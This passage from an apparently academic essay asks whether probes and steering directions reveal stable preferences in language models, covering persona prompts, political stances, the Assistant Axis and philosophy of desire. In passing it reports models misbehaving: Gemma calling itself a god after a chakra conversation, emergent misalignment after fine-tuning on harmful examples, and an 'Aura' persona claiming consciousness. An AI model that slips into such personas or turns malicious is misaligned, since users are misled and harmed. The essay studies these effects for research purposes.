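The researchers then put a short exchange before the questions. A user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the model gave two reversed answers as examples. On questions not used to fit the regression, the margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Gemma's answers changed too, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 11.8%.

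A model has to work out the true answer before it can reliably reverse it, so the facts were probably still present in the activations. The direction seems to have tracked which answer the prompt called for, which in ordinary prompts is also the true one. The ethics direction may likewise track the expected reply rather than anything the model favours.

To find a more robust direction, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the regression with opposite-day prompts in the training data, still labelled by the real facts. They then replayed two ready-made conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Readouts for general science questions changed little, but for questions about the topic under discussion, the margin between factual and non-factual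 answers became negative. For example, the direction at first scored "no" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but later scored "yes" higher.

The answers followed the same pattern. Accuracy on general facts was still 95% after each conversation. It fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, where denying experience counted as correct, and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. Accuracy on general facts stayed high partly because the researchers chose the layer partly for its accuracy on general questions in these same conversations. But the reversal on the topic questions does not depend on that choice, because it occurred across most of the layers where factuality was readable.

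Several follow-up experiments suggest that the role a model plays affects the readouts more than the subject of the conversation does. When Lampinen and colleagues staged an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readouts shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A science fiction story about a language model becoming conscious had a much weaker effect, despite its similar subject. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the readouts moved partway back. They interpret the changes as role play, not as changes in the model's knowledge.

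They tested only a few conversations and took these readouts after the answer was already in the text, so what they read could not have caused the answer. In a separate experiment, they steered along a direction read just before the answer. On questions about chakras, this steering pushed Gemma towards "yes" in an empty prompt but towards "no" after the chakra conversation. On questions about consciousness, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. So a direction's influence on the answer, which the third premise requires, can also depend on the context.

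### A one-line political persona

Political views are closer to the wealth tax example. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a persona through a one-sentence system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The prompt was either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they also ran the model with no system prompt and with an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant.

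One of their measures compares the positions of words. They put 9,493 common words into five templates, such as "What does '...' mean to you?", and averaged the activations to get one vector per word. They built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis by averaging the differences between ten pairs of contrasting words, and measured where every word fell on each axis. The word vectors and the axes came from the same condition, so this measure tracks how concepts relate to each other within a persona.

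With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (r = 0.75). The conservative persona reversed this, so that words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (r = 0.79). The angle between the axes also changed, with a cosine between the liberal and good ends of 0.39 for the liberal persona and −0.47 for the conservative one.

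The differences between the two personas were similar across eight models (average pairwise r = 0.84). They also resembled the differences between simple word models that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (average r = 0.64). The personas therefore reproduce real political associations, but a representation that only describes each side's outlook would do the same. Steering gives some evidence that the associations affect the output. When the researchers steered along one axis and had the model rate words on another, differences between the personas' axes predicted differences in how steering changed the ratings (r = 0.69).

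Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes with no persona, the truth probes on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles and the morality probes on pairs of actions, such as telling a supervisor honestly about an illness and lying about one. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to contested claims and actions. The main linear truth probe gave the median liberal claim an 86% probability of being true without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative one. Three kinds of morality probe gave the median conservative stance a 3% to 21% probability of being acceptable under the liberal persona, and 67% to 97% under the conservative persona.

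The same probes remained accurate on ordinary items under both personas, except for a truth probe built from sparse autoencoder features, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. Probe failure therefore does not explain why the ratings of contested items changed. These ratings shifted while the scale stayed largely stable, which resembles what Gilg and colleagues found for task preferences.

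### Two measures of the default stance

Without a persona, the word positions show no political lean, but the truth and morality probes rate most liberal stances as true or acceptable. The model's answers also endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. A researcher who measured only the word positions might conclude that the default model has no political stance, which fits the absence reading, while one who used only the probes might conclude that it has a liberal stance.

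An average over thousands of words can hide a lean on political subjects. For example, "liberal" and "good" could correlate perfectly for 2% of the words, about 190 of them, and not at all for the rest. If both groups had the same average and spread on each axis, the overall correlation would be 0.02, the same as for the model without a persona. In practice, political words probably vary more along the liberal–conservative axis than words like "spoon", which would make a strong lean easier to detect in the overall correlation.

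The cosine between the axes avoids this problem because it does not average over the vocabulary. With no system prompt, the cosines between the liberal end of the axis and "good", "us", "successful", "strong" and "wise" were all between −0.03 and 0.10. But these cosines concern the political labels, whereas the probes rate particular claims and actions. Llama could rate restrictions on guns as acceptable without associating the word "liberal" with anything good, just as a person can agree with most of a party's policies and have no warm feelings about its name.

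The truth probes' liberal lean may also reflect facts more than values, because the contested claims covered subjects such as climate change and fraud in the 2020 election, where the evidence favours one side. A probe that rates climate change as real is accurate, whatever the model's politics. Even under the conservative persona, the model rarely denied that climate change is real. The morality results are better evidence of a default stance, because no similar body of facts settles whether an action is acceptable.

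The probes agree with the answers, which makes them a more plausible measure than the word positions of what lies behind those answers. But a probe that detects the reply the model is about to give would also agree with them. Neither measure settles whether Llama has a default political stance. A test of the fifth premise on political values therefore needs to specify whether the value is an attitude to a label, to a set of policies or to particular claims, since the default model may have only some of these.

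### When added text turns the direction

Fixed probes show how ratings change along one direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared activations with and without a relevant passage in the prompt to see whether the direction itself changes. They told four models to support or refute a statement and recorded the activations just before the reply. For each statement k, they subtracted the false reply's activations from the true reply's to get a vector v_k. They did this with and without the passage, then measured the angle between the two vectors.

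In early layers the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, with the minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then either stayed small or grew again. The average angle never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training turned the vectors further than passages that agreed with it.

The angle is weaker evidence about truth than it seems. For a true statement, v_k is the "support" activations minus the "refute" activations, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would flip both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, which may or may not involve the statement's truth. Some of the rotation also seems to come from adding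 any text at all. In Llama's final layer, relevant passages about disputed borders turned the vector only 0.7 to 6.9 degrees further than irrelevant or meaningless text did. Larger angles also did not consistently go with larger changes in the output probabilities.

A smaller change to the prompt can also rotate a truth direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on bare statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probe directions in Llama-3.1-8B were almost at right angles. But the directions found with different wordings of the question, such as asking whether the statement was true or false, were closely aligned with one another.

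This suggests that the direction depends more on the model's task than on the wording of the request. The same might be true of values. A direction fitted while a model reads "a wealth tax would reduce inequality" may differ from one fitted while it decides whether to support the tax, even if different wordings of the support question give nearly the same direction. A right angle between two probe directions does not prove that the model uses separate features, but the bare-statement probes also became less accurate when the researchers added the question, and at some layers the drop was sharp.

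### Personas that barely move the readout

Other evidence suggests that role play can leave a representation largely intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras. They wrote false statements that each persona would have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", and scored them with truth probes on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true statement is 1.

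Prompting the model to play these characters changed its answers much more than its readouts. Even fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the readouts for the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. When the researchers had the fine-tuned model assert one of these beliefs and then asked "Are you sure?", it defended the belief only 14% of the time. The noise reading predicts roughly this pattern, because on that reading the model has one underlying set of ratings and a role mostly affects what it says.

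More intensive training had larger effects. One method trains a model on a written description of a character and on the model's own accounts of itself as that character. It raised the readouts by 0.12, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. This fine-tuning raised readouts for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28.

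The small effect of prompting seems to conflict with the reversals in the other two studies, but the studies differ in two important ways, one of which is subject matter. Llama's training text includes a great deal of modern physics that contradicts the aether, while it contains many sincere arguments on both sides of gun ownership. A persona may have more influence on subjects where the training text is divided.

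The two studies also differ in where they took the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues took them at the end of the statement, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues took them at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, where they are likely to contain more information about what the model will say next. Kozlowski and colleagues found the largest persona effects there. When they averaged over the text after the system prompt instead, the differences between the personas' axes were about half as large. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect the coming answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could score the same contested claims at both positions under the political personas.

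### Instructions, agreed facts and the default Assistant

A defender of the noise reading can object that a persona prompt is an instruction, not a rewording. A model told to "respond as a conservative" follows the instruction by giving a conservative's answer. Similarly, an actor can play a villain without changing her own values. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a changed answer under a political persona as a failed paraphrase test. But it narrows the noise reading, because the defender would have to attribute the stable preference to the model's default character and drop the claim that the model has the same preference in every role.

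The objection also fits the conversation with Gemma about consciousness less well than it fits some of the other evidence. Nobody told Gemma to adopt a persona beforehand, but the readouts still changed. Ordinary users can have similar conversations without intending to assign a role.

The readouts for agreed facts and ordinary moral judgments did stay stable, which shows that the probes still worked. But this doesn't favor the noise reading, because all three readings predict it. Liberals and conservatives agree that Paris is in France and that lying to a supervisor about being ill is usually wrong, so neither persona gives the model a reason to rate these items differently. Other prompts could. A persona that enjoys cruelty might disagree about the ordinary moral cases, and the opposite-day prompt reversed the readouts for basic science. To support the noise reading, the readouts would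 have to stay stable on questions where the model's answers vary, which are more often the contested ones.

A more promising reply is that the default Assistant matters most, because most people who ask a chatbot about a wealth tax are talking to it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) provide a theoretical basis for this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposing that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's preferences, much as readers discuss those of a character in a novel. Different readouts for a conservative persona would then be unsurprising, because that persona is a different character.

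The theory also allows for noise. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 first denying and then affirming that 3 + 5 = 8. They suspect the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable Assistant but also tended to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions. Similarly, the wording of a prompt could cause a model to portray a character poorly even though the character's preference had not changed. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

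In the comments on the forum version of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that much of the evidence could have supported the theory whichever way it turned out. Training a model to write insecure code makes it malicious in other settings, according to the theory because malicious people write such code. If the model had remained harmless, the reader argued, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples looked deliberately malicious and that he would not have counted a harmless result as support. The reader conceded that it was harder to explain away another example, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were the 19th century. The context-relative reading has the same weakness when a researcher invents a persona after seeing an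 answer change.

Measuring the persona separately from the answer would reduce this risk. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each role's activations. They then subtracted the average across roles from the default Assistant's average to get a direction. The main dimension along which the roles differed was similar to this direction, and the default Assistant lay very close to one end of that dimension.

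The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. A single emotional message might therefore affect a model's position more than a long conversation about spreadsheets.

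This makes the default Assistant a reasonable context for ordinary policy questions, but researchers can't assume that the model stays in it. A plain question about a wealth tax probably leaves the model close to the Assistant end of the axis, but "I'm terrified this tax will take my family's home" might move it away. Position on the axis also doesn't fully describe the model's values. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but a model that had just played a demon gave more harmful answers than one that had played an angel. A policy analyst and a financial adviser might both be close to the Assistant and still disagree about the tax.

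### Where rewording ends

Swapping the options or replacing "support" with "favour" rewords a question without changing what it asks. A prompt changes the context when it alters who is answering, whose view the user wants or what is at stake. "Respond as a conservative" does this, and so does a long conversation that gives the model a position to defend. "A tax on extreme wealth" and "a levy on family savings" are harder to classify because they could describe the same policy, but the second phrase suggests different victims and perhaps a different adviser.

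The same readouts can support different conclusions depending on whether a change in style counts as a rewording or a new context. In the context-relative column of the earlier table, the invented readouts average 0.99 across the seven policy seminar wordings and −0.47 across the three personal finance wordings. If all ten are rewordings of one question, the readout changes sign under rewording, so the fourth premise fails and there is no stable preference about the tax. If the personal finance wordings count as a separate context, the readout keeps its sign within each context, so the fourth premise holds but the fifth fails, and there are two stable preferences, one for each context.

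A researcher has to draw the line without using the readouts, just as she has to sort wordings into kinds before seeing the answers. She can ask people who have not seen the results to judge whether two prompts ask the same question of the same speaker. She can also check whether a wording moves the model along the Assistant Axis or changes its readouts on other questions. She should choose questions on which the suspected personas would disagree, such as questions about other taxes in the case of the financial adviser. General knowledge questions would be a poor choice, because Gemma's readouts for basic science hardly moved even after it seemingly declared itself a god.

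A prompt may affect one measure but not another. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to Gemma's prompt barely changed its task preferences. But when Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama to respond as a helpful AI assistant, the correlation between "liberal" and "good" rose from 0.02 to 0.21. These results do not conflict, because the models and measures differ, but researchers need to test even a bland instruction on the value they are studying before they can assume it changes nothing.

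## When a stable internal state counts as a preference

Suppose a readout for the wealth tax passes every test described so far. It follows the model's own choices rather than a party's, affects those choices, and holds steady under paraphrase while the model stays in its default character. The sixth premise is that such a state is a preference. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to want something.

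### Standing and occurrent desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) separates occurrent desires, which are active in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. Nora wants tea now and keeps thinking about it. Ben has wanted new skates for two or three months, but the desire surfaces only occasionally. Some philosophers accept only occurrent desires as real and treat standing desires as dispositions to produce occurrent ones. One difficulty for this view is that standing desires seem to explain things, such as why a new tin on a kitchen counter catches Nora's attention.

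A readout exists only while the model is processing text, so it can at most measure an occurrent preference, one the model has at that moment. Only the weights persist between conversations, so a standing preference for the tax would have to be something in them that reliably produces a favourable state whenever the tax comes up. On the noise reading, the model has a standing preference. A single favourable readout is little evidence of this, and similar readouts across many wordings are better evidence.

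Someone can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when they long to stay in bed while getting up and making breakfast. A favourable readout in a run that ends in "no" could therefore reflect a real preference that something else overrode.

The distinction between standing and occurrent preferences also splits the absence reading into two possibilities. The wording may produce the answer directly, without the model ever favouring anything. Or each wording may produce a brief preference, which produces the answer and then disappears. In the second case, the model has no standing preference but has an occurrent one each time it answers, and its readout changes along with its answer.

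### Three accounts of one case

Suppose the readout adds 0.6 to the log-odds of a yes in every wording, but the model says yes in only half of a large set of wordings. This is awkward for the noise reading, because in Thurstone's model a chooser who splits evenly over many wordings has no preference either way. To still claim that the model favours the tax, a defender of that reading has to assume that the other influences push towards no by about 0.6 on average.

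A habit of saying no, like the one Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have this effect. The reversed question, "Is a wealth tax a bad idea?", would then reveal the preference, because the habit and the readout would both favor no. The model would answer no 77% of the time, ignoring variation among wordings. If it also split evenly on the reversed question, a yes/no habit could not explain this.

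On representational accounts, a preference is an internal state that plays a certain causal role. The encyclopedia lists some of the usual candidates for that role: a creature that desires something typically does what it believes will bring it about, enjoys the prospect, tends to believe it good and notices reasons for having it. In the functionalist version, a desire is any internal state that plays enough of these roles. The constant readout could therefore be a preference despite the even split, as long as it makes yes more likely than it would otherwise be. Similarly, a parent may do less for a child's welfare when sleepy than when wide awake, but want it just as much.

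This account is the most favourable to the noise reading, but it makes the third premise essential, because a readout that affects nothing is not a preference, however constant it is. The verdict also depends on which role a state must play to count as a preference. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed, so on his theory the readout would not be a desire unless adjustments within a conversation count as this kind of learning.

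In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to desire or value something is to have a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think in certain ways. A father who wants his daughter to do well in school encourages her, feels disappointed when she fails and rejects plans that conflict with her education. Any stored representation behind this pattern matters only because it supports the pattern. In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel imagines a being built much like us that has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, criticise them or think less of people who wear them. He concludes that it doesn't find them hideous, whatever its inner architecture. On this view, a constant readout from a language model's internal states doesn't amount to a preference if the model lacks the matching pattern of dispositions.

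An even split on one question is only part of the model's pattern of behavior, though. The model might still defend the tax in essays, include it in budgets it drafts and object to proposals to repeal it. Schwitzgebel's dispositions also hold only when other things are equal. A devoted father, for example, won't encourage homework while the house is on fire. A defender of the noise reading could likewise treat confusing wordings as abnormal conditions that interfere with the model's answers. She would have to specify the normal conditions in advance, because otherwise she could explain away every "no" answer.

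If the model is divided in everything it does, Schwitzgebel's category of in-between desire may fit it best. His example is a dieter who reaches for chocolate cake while planning ways to avoid it. It is not quite right to say either that he wants the cake or that he doesn't. None of the three readings of the varying answers describes such a model well, because each assumes that the model either has or lacks a preference in a given context.

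Schwitzgebel's pattern includes conscious feelings, so on his view a system without experience could at best be a borderline case. He suggests the term "belief*" for cases where a system has the right behaviour and the right transitions between cognitive states, whether or not it is conscious. A similar notion of "preference*" would be enough for a researcher who only wants to predict what a model will do.

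Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a preference if attributing one is part of the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman propose that conversations with the model are best explained by desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, together with goals that the prompt supplies.

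When the model's answers split evenly between yes and no, the hypothesis that it favours the tax predicts yes every time and is right half the time. Suppose the model said yes whenever the question was worded like a policy seminar, and no whenever it was worded like a personal finance column. We could then predict every answer by assuming that the model wants to help whoever seems to be asking, without assuming it has any attitude to the tax itself. The internal readout could count as evidence that the model favours the tax only if it improved predictions of something else the model does, such as the budgets it drafts.

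The accounts also differ in the opposite case, where the answers are steady but the readout drifts. If the model supports the tax in everything it does, it has the preference on the dispositional account and very probably on the interpretationist one. The drift would then suggest that the probe was measuring the wrong quantity. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. A researcher who requires both would find only partial support for a preference in either case.

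### Preferences that people make up when asked

In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt that stability is a good test of preference even for people. Participants chose between pairs of bets and also set a price for each bet. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

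Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount one could win, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. Zaller and Feldman give a similar account of how people answer political surveys.

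Someone who only made choices, or only set prices, could look perfectly consistent. Stability within one format may therefore come from a steady procedure for producing answers, and so may a readout that stays constant across ten paraphrases of a yes/no question. A researcher who wants evidence of a stored preference should also have the model rate the tax, rank it against other policies and state how much revenue would be worth giving up to have it. In a limited test of this kind, ratings and free-form decisions largely agreed on Huang's moral dilemmas.

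A reversal also doesn't show that the person has no preference. Someone who picks the safer bet presumably wants it at that moment. If people can have preferences that a different question would reverse, it would be arbitrary to deny that a model can have them solely because its answers change. But such a preference may last only as long as the question, and the noise reading requires one that existed before the question was asked.

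### Standards for belief, adapted to values

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

The accuracy standard requires the beliefs that researchers decode from a model to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise, those beliefs could not help explain why the model performs so well. This standard is hard to apply to values because there are no agreed correct answers to check them against. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, finds the same problem when applying these standards to emotions, and suggests that the nearest counterpart of accuracy is whether an emotion is appropriate to its situation.

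One way to judge the accuracy of a value readout is to check whether it agrees with the model's own choices, which many preference probes already aim for. This tests prediction and provides no independent check. Another way is to begin with easy cases. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a stranger's language, which starts with talk about whether it is raining and gets to monetary policy later. For an AI assistant, an easy case might be helping an elderly person versus defrauding one. But a readout that gets such cases right might still be measuring social approval.

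The coherence standard contains the fourth premise, because Herrmann and Levinstein require that rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning leave the decoded belief unchanged. They also require consistency across logical combinations, so that a model that strongly believes a statement strongly disbelieves its negation. Decision theory supplies similar conditions for values. In Richard Jeffrey's version, if V is how desirable something is and P its probability, then for two incompatible possibilities A and B,

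V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a model gives a 1% wealth tax a value of 1.0 and a probability of 0.3, and a 3% tax a value of −0.5 and a probability of 0.1. The value of "a tax of either 1% or 3%" should then be the probability-weighted average, 0.25/0.4, or about 0.63. There is no particular reason to expect a readout that only detects favourable words about taxes to follow this rule. The test is demanding because the researcher also needs the model's probabilities, but a constant score is not enough to pass it.

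Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A representation of truth fails this requirement if its direction for statements about cities is the opposite of its direction for statements about numbers. The standard is stricter for values because a chooser has to make trade-offs between subjects. A belief probe can work well if it scores true statements above false ones within each subject, but a preference probe would also need comparable units across subjects, so that scores of 1 for a tax and 2 for a hospital predict which one the model would give up. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as partly pragmatic, since a representation that varies too much is of little use to researchers. A failure of uniformity is therefore stronger evidence against the probe than against the preference.

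Use requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. A desire has a different role, which steering alone doesn't identify. Suppose a model wants less inequality. It should lean towards a wealth tax if the prompt gives good evidence that the tax would reduce inequality, and against the tax if the evidence shows the reverse. The readout for less inequality should be the same in both prompts. A direction that only makes "yes" more likely would not produce this pattern.

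The four standards do not include stability over time. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some of a model's beliefs to persist within a conversation, but they leave the question open because such constraints are more controversial even for people. There is less reason to require stability of desires. Schwitzgebel's desire for a beer still counts as a desire even though it vanishes once he has the beer.

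### Desire, habit and "bread and butter"

Patrick Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI* (abstract on PhilPeople) weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems. One consideration is that engineers train many of these systems by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, and similar learning accompanies desires in people and animals. In earlier work, Butlin argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained only to match given outputs are not. On that view, whether a system is an agent depends partly on its training history, which a readout of its internal states doesn't reveal. Chatbots usually go through both kinds of training.

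Butlin also uses experiments on incentive learning to separate desires from basic drives such as hunger. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets when they weren't hungry. When they later became hungry, they did not press more until they had eaten the pellets while hungry. Hunger alone did not make them value the pellets more. A language model's general tendency to agree may be closer to a drive than to a desire for any particular policy.

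Butlin accepted in 2024 that many language agents, which combine a language model with components such as memory and tools, are genuine agents. But according to course slides from Sorbonne Université, he holds that a desire must play a richer role than representing a goal, and that current language agents therefore probably lack desires. Beckmann and Butlin cite a later chapter by Butlin among works arguing that language models can form something like desires. These positions are compatible if a state can be "something like" a desire without playing all of that role.

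Word order is a good test of how rich a role an internal state must play to count as a preference. English speakers say "bread and butter" far more often than "butter and bread", although both are grammatical. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 such pairs in eight languages. It compares the probability that six models gave to each order with that order's frequency in large collections of web text. Qwen3-4B favoured the more common English order 78% of the time.

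The researchers then trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict the strength of each convention, which they defined as

strength = |p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of uses in the more common order. A pair that writers put in the usual order 95% of the time has a strength of 0.45. They kept all eight versions of a pair in the same part of the data. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the actual strengths. A sparser probe reached 0.522 using an average of only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in each activation vector.

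Steering was less successful. A push towards greater strength should make a model favour its usual order more firmly, but large pushes in that direction weakened the preferences. Pushes in the opposite direction also weakened the preference for "men and women" over "women and men". Yang and colleagues conclude that the representation is causally active, but general disturbance could equally explain why pushes in both directions weakened preferences, and they report no comparison with random directions.

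Suppose someone found a direction in a model's activations that controlled word order in every language. It would do well on uniformity and on a simple test of use. Its accuracy would be easier to assess than that of a direction for values, because it could be checked against collections of text. The word-order preference would probably also survive most paraphrases of the surrounding prompt. Yet few people would conclude that the model values one word order over another.

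Theories of human desire face a similar objection. If desiring something only means being disposed to bring it about, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. Many philosophers therefore say that desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A writer who cared about the order of "bread and butter" would correct an editor who reversed it, or accept a clumsier sentence to keep it. A habit of repeating common phrases explains the word order just as well, but it involves no such flexibility.

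A model's support for the wealth tax needs the same test. The model may say yes because favourable sentences about the tax are common in its training text, and the representation behind that habit could be extremely stable and easy to decode and steer. To show that the model has more than a verbal habit, researchers could test whether it chooses different means to the same end when the facts change, and whether it gives up something else it favours to achieve that end. Experiments in which models carry out the tasks they choose come closer to this test than questionnaires do, but a model can also choose a familiar type of task out of habit.

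### The network, the conversation or the persona

A state with the right role must also belong to something. David Chalmers considers several candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). One is the model, meaning the function its weights define. Another is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which computers run it. He rejects the model partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts. He prefers what he calls a thread, which can continue through a conversation even if the company switches models partway.

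Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance and add two candidates based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona's behaviour wherever that persona appears, so a single Assistant is present in many conversations at once. The choice among these views determines which readouts a researcher should compare.

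| Holder of the preference | Where the readouts need to agree |
|---|---|
| Model | In every conversation and persona |
| Virtual instance | Within one conversation |
| Instance-persona | Within one conversation, while the persona is active |
| Model-persona | In every conversation where the persona is active |

Experimenters usually put each wording in a new conversation. If preferences belong to virtual instances, each conversation has a different holder, so seven yes answers and three noes show disagreement among ten individuals rather than one individual changing its mind. To test whether one individual answers consistently, a researcher could repeat the question within a conversation, but the model would have access to its earlier answers and might repeat them. She could instead copy the conversation just before the question and ask a different wording in each copy, but she would have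 to decide whether the copies are still one individual.

The usual experiments make most sense on the model-persona view, since ten conversations can then test a single Assistant. The view also allows some differences between conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe a persona that is told of an event in one conversation and told something incompatible with it in another. They regard the resulting beliefs as different branches of one mind. Similarly, an Assistant that has read a report of capital flight may oppose the tax while another copy supports it, and both may still want the same things for the economy.

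The evidence that readouts change with the persona counts against the view that the model itself holds the preferences. In Gilg and colleagues' study, the preference probe's readouts moved only part of the way towards each new character's choices, so Beckmann and Butlin somewhat overstate the result when they write that the probe follows what the current persona prefers. The model-persona view also requires personas to occupy distinct regions of activation space, so that researchers can identify the same persona again. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence of such regions for the Assistant, for an "evil" persona and for Aura, the persona that claims to be conscious. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin don't claim to have settled the matter, and expresses doubt that people's ordinary idea of an AI includes activation vectors or persona regions.

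Jonathan Birch argues that no single mind persists through a conversation to hold a preference, because successive steps share little more than a transcript and the same weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also passes along internal states that the transcript doesn't contain. For instance, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began and guided the words leading up to the rhyme.

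They also tested how a persona persists, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted the persona Aura. They edited the stored activations for the model's own earlier words, moving them by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When the model was asked who it was, all ten answers without the edit used the phrase "ghost in the machine", and every answer with the edit used "language model". The conversation text was the same in both cases, so the persona depended at least partly on internal states from earlier turns. This supports some continuity within a conversation, although the experiment changed the model's character and did not measure its preferences.

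In another experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the Assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. This had almost no effect on its position while it read the user's messages. They suggest that the axis represents the user during those messages. The result comes from one conversation and one direction, but if value directions behave similarly, a readout over the words "this tax will ruin my family" may measure the user's attitude. A researcher studying the Assistant's preferences should therefore also take readouts while the model writes its reply.
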